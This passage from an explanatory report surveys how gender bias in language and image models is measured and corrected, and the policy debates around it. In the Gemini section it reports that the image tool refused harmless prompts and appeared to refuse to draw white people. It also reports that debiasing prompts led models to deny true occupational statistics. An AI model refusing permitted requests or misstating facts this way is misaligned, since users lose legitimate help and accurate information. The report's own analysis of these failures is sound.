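Jiang and colleagues separated the choice of gender from the writing of the response. They gave the model a steering token for each gender, and the model produces one of these tokens before its response. If the target for dental assistants is 92% women, the model should produce the female token 92% of the time and then write a response that matches it.

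One part of the loss is the KL divergence between the target shares and the probabilities of the steering tokens. The other part trains the response to match the token, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that labels each response as desirable or undesirable. For every occupation, the training data includes 100 responses in the target proportions, each with its matching token, and contrasts them with responses for the other gender. After training, the program draws a steering token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the user's request and lets the model continue.

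The trained model can estimate a share for occupations nobody has listed, whereas a random draw needs a target for every request. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training on British occupations and testing on American ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error against real-world shares was 0.078, slightly lower than the 0.086 after training on the American list. The two lists probably contain many similar jobs, which would make the test easier.

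They compared their method with simpler ones on the same test of 100 direct questions per occupation, extended to race and sentiment. The scores below are mean absolute errors for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six targets: real-world and equal gender shares for British and for American occupations, and equal shares for race and for sentiment.

| Method | US gender, real-world shares | US gender, even split | Average over six targets |
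|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.267 |
| Stating the target in the prompt | 0.231 | 0.409 | 0.311 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.247 | 0.051 | 0.135 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.177 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Steering tokens | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.085 |

Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error. This is not very surprising, because the model writes each answer without seeing the other 99. To follow an instruction such as "90% male", it would have to choose male at random with 90% probability each time.

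Plain fine-tuning used the same responses in the target proportions, without steering tokens or rejected alternatives. It did slightly better than steering tokens on the even split for American occupations, where an error of 0.051 is close to what chance alone would produce. On real-world shares, it did worse than no training. In principle, plain fine-tuning should be able to match any proportions in its examples, because the examples are most probable when the model's probabilities equal those proportions. The failure may therefore come more from how Jiang and colleagues trained the model than from the method.

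Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, had an error of exactly 0.500 on the even gender targets in all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested. This is the largest error possible for an even split between two genders, and they interpret it as the model always naming the same gender. They explain that DPO pushes a model toward a single best response.

The mathematics of DPO supports this explanation for unequal targets. If a share t of the pairs prefer a female answer, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's log-odds of answering "female" have moved from their starting value by

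log(t / (1 − t)) / β,

where β controls how far training can move the model. For software developers, t is 0.21. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds fall by about 13, and women practically disappear from the answers. Jiang and colleagues did indeed find 0% women among software developers after DPO.

For an even target, t is 0.5 and the formula gives a shift of zero. The pairs that favor women and those that favor men should cancel out and leave the ratio unchanged. The complete collapse must therefore come from something in training that the formula doesn't capture, which Jiang and colleagues did not identify. DPO was also unstable inside their own method. When they used it instead of KTO to match the response to the steering token, the error reached 0.50 on some targets but stayed near 0.10 on others.

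Steering tokens worked much less well in stories. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's gender error in stories about American occupations was 0.38 against an even split and 0.26 against real-world shares. Training changed neither figure. However, the method improved the balance of positive, negative and neutral stories, reducing that error from 0.42 to 0.32. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

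## Checking whether the change holds in real tasks

Jiang and colleagues' steering tokens brought a model's direct answers close to the target but left the gender skew in its stories unchanged. A developer who had tested only the answers would have missed the skew. Relying on scores from word vectors or template sentences carries a similar risk, because users see only what a program does in a task.

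### Do embedding scores predict behaviour?

Intrinsic measures of bias are based on a model's own vectors or probabilities, while extrinsic measures are based on how a system treats different groups in a task. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether intrinsic scores for embeddings predict extrinsic ones.

Researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and used them in two kinds of program, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech in tweets. They then made the embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, for example pushing *she* away from *housekeeper* and toward *analyst*. They avoided projection because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it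 leaves a word's neighbours largely the same. After each change, they measured the WEAT effect size and the program's performance gap between groups.

If WEAT were a reliable guide, a lower score would go with a smaller gap in every row of this table.

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, English, gender | moderate positive correlation | no significant correlation |
| Hate speech, English, gender | none overall | none overall |
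| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | none | moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | none overall | none overall |

In the English hate speech task, two opposite correlations between WEAT and the gap in recall cancelled out. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the program caught. The correlation was positive when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues moved the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The same improvement in WEAT could therefore accompany a smaller or larger gap in recall, depending on which method the developer used.

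Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that mismatched word lists partly explained the weak correlation between WEAT scores and bias in tasks. The WEAT lists contrast careers with family and science with the arts, whereas the pronoun test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and took the WEAT words from each task's own data. This raised the correlation on the pronoun task to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. On hate speech against women and men, the correlation remained weak, between −0.14 and 0.33, possibly because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the task depends on more than word associations.

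WEAT can't replace testing on the task itself, even when the two are strongly correlated. In Katô and Miyao's results, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could still leave a gap of about 10 points in the pronoun program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Language models show a similar dependence on the test data. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with task bias when both came from the same dataset, but the correlation nearly vanished when the intrinsic score came from a different one (r² = 0.025). *Bias after Prompting* used one measure and one set of sentences throughout, and found correlations of at least 0.94 between the gender bias in four models' next-word probabilities and the bias in their answers to prompts. A model's associations seem to carry over into use, but a bias score from one set of sentences is poor evidence of how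 biased the model will be on another.

Correlations also don't show what happens when a developer deliberately changes a model. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" This cut the gap between the two probabilities by 85% to 93%. They then trained the edited and original models to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records. The edited models treated women and men more equally in 23 of 27 comparisons.

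Most of these improvements were much smaller than the change in the answers. In Llama 3.1, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. Part of that difference reflects real incomes in the data, so an accurate model would still show some difference. On the credit data, the same model's gap in favourable predictions rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

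### Pronoun tests and WinoBias

The pronoun task in these studies uses WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences from 2018 that covers 40 occupations. A typical pair is:

- "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."
- "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients."

The physician has the clients in both sentences. A program that chooses the physician for *he* and the secretary for *she* is relying on the stereotype instead of the meaning. Half of the sentences also contain a grammatical cue, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". *Him* cannot refer to the secretary, because the sentence would then need *himself*.

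WinoBias exposed large gaps in older programs, but it leaves little room to measure progress in newer ones. In *Bias after Prompting*, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, correctly answered 99.0% of the sentences with a grammatical cue when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 97.0% when it didn't. Without the cue, the rate at which the model chose a given occupation differed between *he* and *she* by an average of 17.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points with the cue.

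More fundamentally, WinoBias doesn't test which pronoun a model would choose, because every sentence supplies one. A model could get every sentence right and still make every software developer in its stories a man. The test also sorts occupations only into male and female ones, so it can't check whether a model meets a target such as 21% or 92%. The sentences have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

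In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether tests of this kind identify the model that writes the least biased text. Their short tests used WinoBias questions and the probabilities of male and female words after openings such as "accountant is". Their writing tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. They tried seven models and asked for 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task.

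Of the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on every short test. In the nine comparisons of written text (three measures on three tasks), it was the least biased only twice, while a model picked at random each time would be the least biased three times on average. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories was little evidence about user profiles. These are only a few models from 2023, but the later steering-token results support the same conclusion.

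### Associations in models that pass direct questions

Many developers train chatbots not to endorse stereotypes, which makes direct questions less informative. Bai, Wang and colleagues started with GPT-4 in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) because it did well on such questions. When a benchmark question gave too little information to single out a person, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

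They then gave indirect tests to eight chat models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca and three sizes of Llama 2. The main tests ran from March to May 2024 and covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The word-association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names, such as *Julia* or *Ben*, after each. For gender, the score is

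bias = (share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female) + (share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male) − 1.

In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between *girl* and *boy*. Five of the seven subjects it gave to *girl* were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to *boy* were in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped sorting scores 1, and random sorting averages 0.

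In the decision test, the model chooses between people. For example, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. All the models except the smallest Llama 2 showed similar levels of bias on this stereotype, typically giving Ben the management workshop.

Across all 21 stereotypes, the association scores were significantly above zero (t = 76.39), and the models made stereotyped decisions significantly more than half the time (t = 36.25). The t values are so large mainly because the tests used tens of thousands of prompts. Dividing each by the square root of the number of responses gives an effect size of about 0.42 standard deviations for associations and 0.22 for decisions, which are small to moderate by the usual conventions. These are averages, and scores were lower for gender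 than for race.

To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write a word-association list and then make a decision in the same prompt. In their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 makes such decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time. The true link may be weaker, because GPT-4 made the decision right after writing its word list.

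The form of the question also affected the results. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. The difference was much larger when it had to divide the subjects between a woman and a man. The workshop question also gives the model little information besides the names. The test is good at finding associations, but it probably exaggerates their influence on decisions about people with known qualifications.

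### The same test on newer models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test on newer models, with and without reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer). They used 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, three of them about gender, and ran each test 50 times.

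| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the associations were still strong in every model. Reasoning reduced them sharply in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and hardly at all in the other two. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models in use at the end of 2026.

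Reasoning lowered association scores more for women and careers than for almost any other topic, but Apsel and Jones found no such reduction for ordinary words with good or bad associations, such as *restore* and *cause*. This may be because the models detected the social stereotypes while reasoning and balanced their answers to avoid them. *Could you be wrong* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when prompted to reconsider them. A request for a bedtime story may not trigger the same correction, so a low association score with reasoning switched on is weak evidence that a model's stories will be less biased.

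### Overcorrection

Fine-tuning can also overshoot, leaving a model strongly biased toward the opposite of the stereotype. Arzaghi and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that makes stereotyped answers less probable and the opposite answers more probable, but doesn't reward an even split. The simpler method reduced the probability of the stereotyped answer from 0.81 to 0.00 in Gemma 2 and from 0.71 to 0.01 in Phi-3. Their method, which adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities, gave 0.45 and 0.49.

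Scores without a sign can hide the direction of a bias, because a model that always gives the stereotyped answer is as far from an even split as one that never does. Katô and Miyao replaced a KL-based score with a signed difference for this reason. Lum and colleagues reported both the average distance from an even split and the skew, which is the average share of men minus the average share of women.

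Some recent models already lean toward women before anyone fine-tunes them toward a target. Gadhia and colleagues found this in OLMo 3's stories, and Karvonen and Marks found it in hiring tests. Other models showed the older skew toward men, including Gemma 2 in its stories about lawyers and the models that Jiang and colleagues asked about software developers.

Differences between the models explain some of this, since OLMo 3 is newer than Gemma 2 and was trained differently. The task also matters. A direct question about gender leads models toward the more common answer, but a story has no correct answer, so training that encourages varied characters could affect stories more.

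Some of the findings don't conflict at all, because the overall share of women can rise while the stereotyped order of occupations stays the same. Suppose a model's stories match the US workforce and further training triples the odds of a female character in every occupation:

| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 21% | 44% |
| An evenly split occupation | 50% | 75% |
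| Dental assistants | 92% | 97% |

Women are now over-represented in all three occupations, but software developers are still the least likely to be women and dental assistants the most likely. A study that compares women's share of each occupation with official statistics will find too many women, while one that measures the association between gender and occupation will still find the stereotype. OLMo 3 shows both patterns.

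The hiring and workshop results can also both be true. The hiring tests used real résumés, whereas the workshop test compares two people and gives little information about their abilities. A model could invite more women to interviews for IT jobs and still assign Ben the management workshop. The models were about a year apart, so running both tests on the same current models would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

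A developer should check which way a model is skewed before correcting it, because training data designed to add women would increase the skew in a model that already writes about too many of them.

### A checking procedure

After moving a model toward a target, a developer can check the result in five steps:

1. **Use occupations that were not in the training set.** When Smith and colleagues did this, two of six such occupations had become less balanced. The list should include mostly male, mostly female and mixed jobs, because a method can improve one group and damage another.
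2. **Write new phrasings.** These should resemble real requests and differ from the training prompts. The developer should report the results for each phrasing as well as the average, and switch reasoning on or off to match what users will get.
3. **Collect long outputs.** For each occupation, the developer should count women, men, and characters whose gender is nonbinary or unclear, and report whether women are above or below the target. If a program does the counting, a person should check a sample.
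4. **Test decisions as well as descriptions.** Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish harmful portrayals of a group from unfair distribution of opportunities such as jobs. To test for unfair decisions, the developer can change only the name on a résumé and compare the results, both for single candidates and for rankings. One measure may not be enough. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a program that ranked job applications passed the usual checks, including one on who stayed in the top ten, although measures of rank stability still found differences.
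5. **Draw enough samples for the claim.** For a true share p and n independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 stories about one occupation, a true share of 50% can be measured only to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 5 points takes about 400 stories, and getting within 2 points takes about 2,400. Comparing a model before and after training is harder because both measurements contain error. With 100 stories from each version, the margin of error for the change is about 14 points.

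Estimating an average over many occupations takes fewer stories per occupation. Lum and colleagues collected 30 stories for each of 40 occupations from the Llama models. With that many, the margin of error is about 18 points for a single evenly split occupation but only about 3 points for women's average share across all 40. That is enough to detect a general lean toward men or women, but not enough to establish that the model has reached its target for lawyers.

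## Deciding which requests the target applies to

A developer who chooses a target distribution must also decide which requests it applies to. Suppose the developer adjusts a model so that 41% of the lawyers in its stories are women. That share would be wrong for a picture of the US Supreme Court in 1950, when all nine justices were men, and it doesn't help decide whether a particular lawyer deserves an interview.

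### Open, factual and historical requests, and decisions about people

| Request | Example | What a sound answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Write a story about a dental assistant" | Draws the character's gender from the target distribution, unless the user has specified it |
| Factual | "What share of dental assistants are women?" | Gives the official figure with its place and year, here about 92% in the US in 2024 |
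| Historical | "Draw the US Supreme Court in 1950" | Follows the record for that time and place |
| Decision about a person | "Should we interview this applicant?" | Judges the qualifications, and stays the same if only the name changes |

The dispute over equal and official shares mostly concerns open requests.

Some historical requests don't name a specific person or group. A request for "a doctor in London in 1850" leaves the gender open, but nearly every doctor there at the time was a man. The model should follow the proportions of that period rather than the target, and a user who wants an alternative history can ask for one.

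Ignoring gender is usually right in decisions about people, but there are exceptions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men. A program that advises people on their legal duties has to treat men and women differently here.

Many requests fit more than one category. A story set in a Chicago law firm in 1955 is both open and historical. A reference letter is a piece of writing, but an employer will use it to judge someone.

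When the purpose is unclear, a program can offer a choice. Wang and colleagues mention the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender. Google Translate gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works well for a sentence but would be clumsy for a long story.

A developer can limit a change to open requests, for example by switching on a LoRA adapter only for them. But the system then has to recognize which requests are open, and it will sometimes misclassify them.

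### Gemini's images of people

The best-known case of a target applied too widely is the image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. According to Gizmodo (2024), it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) blamed the feature's errors on two failures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

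Google stopped generating images of people, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before they returned. He also wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image, and that a request set in a particular cultural or historical context should produce an accurate picture.

Google still aimed to show a range of people in response to open requests. Its explanation gives no figures and few technical details, so it is hard to tell how common either failure was. Historical prompts with known answers would detect the first failure. A tester could detect the second by comparing how often the model refuses prompts that differ only in the group they name.

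### From DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI has published more about the mix of people in its images, beginning with a problem caused by its own safety work. Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data. It found that this reduced the frequency of *woman* in the captions by 14% and of *man* by only 6%. In a test with an earlier model, the prompt "a ceo" produced mostly men before the filtering and almost only men afterwards.

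To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. Each image then received the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. The weighting undid the effect of the filters but left the original skew toward male chief executives.

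In July 2022, OpenAI added a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Applied to gender, that would make about half of the firefighters women, far more than their share of actual firefighters. Users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the figure does not show how diverse the images became.

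For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote vague requests to include more varied descriptions of people before passing them to the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how closely they followed its intended behaviour. The version it released scored 64.0, up from 60.8 before tuning. A second model that rewrote the prompts again could raise the score to 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler version partly because it was faster. OpenAI also acknowledged that its default mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

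OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed figures, comparing DALL·E 3 with the image generator that replaced it in ChatGPT. The prompts, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", did not specify race or gender.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men among people shown alone | 86% | 79% |
| Men among people shown in groups | 61% | 56% |
| Prompts for one person that produced more than one gender in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
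| White people among those shown alone | 90% | 67% |
| Images that matched expectations when the prompt implied fixed attributes | 92% | 97% |

The newer model produced 21% women on average, but the share varied widely between prompts. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, only about 1% of prompts would produce 20 men in a row. Instead, 54% of prompts produced the same gender all 20 times. The model seems to have linked many descriptions firmly to one gender, so a developer who checked only the overall share would miss most of the problem.

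OpenAI wrote that the data did not imply a single correct balance. Yet it planned to judge progress partly by Shannon entropy, a measure of variety that gives its highest score to equal shares across groups, but said it did not expect to reach either extreme.

The last row of the table covers prompts such as "the founding fathers", so it tests for the first of Gemini's two failures. A score of 97% suggests that a model can show a wider range of people in response to open-ended requests without depicting historical figures inaccurately more often.

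In 2023, OpenAI described the people in DALL·E 3's images as disproportionately white, young and female, but in the 2025 figures, 86% of the people shown alone were men. The results may differ because OpenAI's description was based partly on early users' own requests, before the company tuned the rewriting of requests.

OpenAI's more recent system cards don't show whether the mix has changed since. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, focus on harmful content and ways to identify generated images. Neither contains figures on the gender or race of the people shown.

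### Testing whether a model recognizes relevant differences

Most fairness tests would not detect a model that ignores group differences when they matter. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same. More than half also had unclear aims. For example, a test in which a model completes "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

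They built eight benchmarks with clearer aims, four about facts and four about values, each with 2,000 questions. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. A factual question might ask which of two groups was overrepresented in a US occupation in 2020. A legal question asks which item a clothing store with a headwear ban could forbid at an interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

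Every question has three options, which are one group, the other group, or no difference. Two scores summarize the answers:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) and CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

A counts the times the model correctly distinguished between the groups. B and C count its errors on those questions, where it chose the wrong group or answered that there was no difference. D and E count the times it picked one group or the other when it should have treated them alike.

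Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its CtxtAware score is 600/800 = 0.75. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on DiffAware, even though it would do well on many older fairness tests.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better MMLU scores tended to do better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

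They then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. Prompts of this kind include "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". DiffAware fell in nearly every case, especially on the questions about values. The main exception was a benchmark about religious persecution and asylum. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the prompt they answered that neither women nor men were. Prompts that encouraged models to recognize differences could raise DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

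The factual results are the most useful here because they show that a general instruction to be unbiased can make a model deny a true statistic. The results on values depend on whether one accepts the intended answers. One benchmark has questions about whether employers and others should try harder to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject some of its answers. Wang and colleagues recommend using only the benchmarks that suit the task and generally advise against averaging them. The scores also combine gender with race, religion and other attributes, and the models are two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models handle gender in particular.

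### Developers, customers and users

Most users never specify a character's gender, so the developer sets a default. A business that builds on the model may need a different one. For example, a children's publisher might want equal shares of male and female characters, while a company that simulates the workforce needs shares that match official statistics. Developers can let these customers change the default by adding their own instructions.

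In fiction and pictures, there is a good case for letting the user's explicit choice override both. OpenAI expects its model to follow a user who specifies someone's race or gender, even if the result is historically inaccurate. That case does not extend to decisions about other people. An employer, for example, should not be able to make a hiring tool prefer men simply by asking.

### The US order on "woke AI"

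Governments can influence the default through what they buy. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy when users ask for facts or analysis. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

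The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". As an example, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, apparently a reference to Gemini.

Read literally, the phrase could cover any deliberate change to women's share of the lawyers in a model's stories, including a change toward official statistics, such as reducing the excess of women in OLMo 3's stories. The order does not set a correct share for open requests, and its truth-seeking principle concerns only factual requests. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing material such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and evaluations. A developer that publishes its target therefore has a reasonable argument that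 it complies, though agencies may disagree.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the detailed guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget that December, repeats the two principles but drops the order's reference to DEI as an example of "ideological dogmas". Vendors must supply a usage policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. Agencies need to follow the guidance only "where practicable" for image generators, which were the source of the order's own example.

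Agencies have since been turning the guidance into contract terms:

- The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May.
- The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, revised its draft contract clause in June. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the new title focused on safeguarding data.
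- GSA issued the clause around the end of September as a deviation from the usual purchasing regulations. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, found that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.
- The Pentagon sent its own guidance to acquisition leaders in October, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported.

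Trump defended the order by saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself argues more carefully that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Gemini's historical images lend this some support. So does a Washington Post analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues, as described in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). However, that analysis concerned political opinions, so it doesn't show what mix of people appears in a model's stories.

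Some critics object to the order's aims. Brookings, a research institute, contrasts the order with President Biden's earlier one, which emphasized protection against unlawful AI discrimination, and asks whether the new approach invites discrimination. Others accept the aims but doubt the enforcement. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the principles but objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The government expanded its use even though civil society groups had warned that it produced conspiratorial content and Holocaust denial talking points.

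The software industry worries instead that the rules may be too strict. 商傳媒 reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called GSA's draft terms vague and hard to implement. The alliance argued that language models give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts".

Both complaints are justified for the mix of people in open requests, because neither the order nor the guidance sets a target that vendors or independent testers can measure against.

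### The EU's rules on data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates data for high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

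Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no ratio for a model's output, and a chatbot that only writes stories would not normally count as high-risk. Representative data can still lead to unfair decisions. A company's complete hiring records, for example, represent its past applicants perfectly but also contain any unfair preference for men. The duty to look for discriminatory bias therefore matters more here than the duty to use representative data.

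The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so developers need to check which date is in force. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had a lighter duty to document, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases in the training data.

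Under Vought's guidance, US agencies can ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. A developer that sells in both the US and the EU may therefore have to disclose changes it made to comply with the AI Act.

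## What the change costs in accuracy

In his order, President Trump warns against models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Whether moving a model toward a target distribution sacrifices accuracy depends on what accuracy means, because the same change can improve it in one sense and reduce it in another. Accuracy can mean guessing correctly about an individual, such as whether a particular nurse is a woman. It can mean matching a population, so that women make up the same share of nurses in a model's stories as in the nursing workforce. It can also mean general ability, such as predicting ordinary text or answering exam questions.

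### Guessing a nurse's gender

Suppose 90% of nurses are women, and a program has to choose *she* or *he* for nurses about whom it knows nothing else. If it chooses *she* with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

| How the program chooses | Correct guesses | Women among the nurses it describes | Distance from the real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *she* | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
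| *She* 90% of the time | 82% | 90% | 0 points |
| *She* 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 40 points |

If 90% of nurses are women, always choosing *she* gives the most correct guesses but leaves out every male nurse. Choosing *she* 90% of the time matches the profession's gender ratio but is right less often. An even split is less accurate than either and further from the real ratio, which is a drawback if the developer wants the output to match the workforce.

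The table also shows how maximizing accuracy can amplify a skew. The chance of being right rises linearly with q, so it keeps rising past 90% and peaks at 100%. Without other information, the most accurate guesser would always name the majority, even if women were only 51% of nurses.

Ordinary language-model training doesn't have this flaw, because it penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word. The average penalty for the nurses is

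−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.9. An even split raises the penalty from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The difference, 0.37, is exactly the KL divergence between the real shares and an even split. A model pays this price only where the text has not already revealed the nurse's gender.

Amplification can return when the program picks words. If it always picks the most probable word, a model with an accurate 90–10 split in favor of *she* will write *she* every time. Many programs instead draw words at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 90–10 into about 99–1.

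Wrong guesses about gender matter when the text describes a real person, as when a program translates a letter about a nurse from a language without gendered pronouns. A nurse in a new story has no gender until the model assigns one, so the first column of the table doesn't apply there.

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) derives a formal trade-off between factual accuracy about groups and fairness, using measures based on accuracy, entropy and KL divergence. In the nurse example, an even split has the highest entropy but is 40 points from the true figure of 90%. The conflict matters less if a model uses the 90% figure for factual questions and the even split only in stories. But a crude change can distort the facts too, as Wang and colleagues found with debiasing prompts. For factual questions, they suggest having the model look up relevant documents before it answers.

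### Zhao and Gordon's bound

A program that always chooses *she* is right 90% of the time, but all its errors are about men, and it is wrong about every one of them. If it chooses *she* 90% of the time, it is wrong about 10% of the women and 90% of the men. With an even split, it is wrong about half of each, so the two error rates still add up to 100%.

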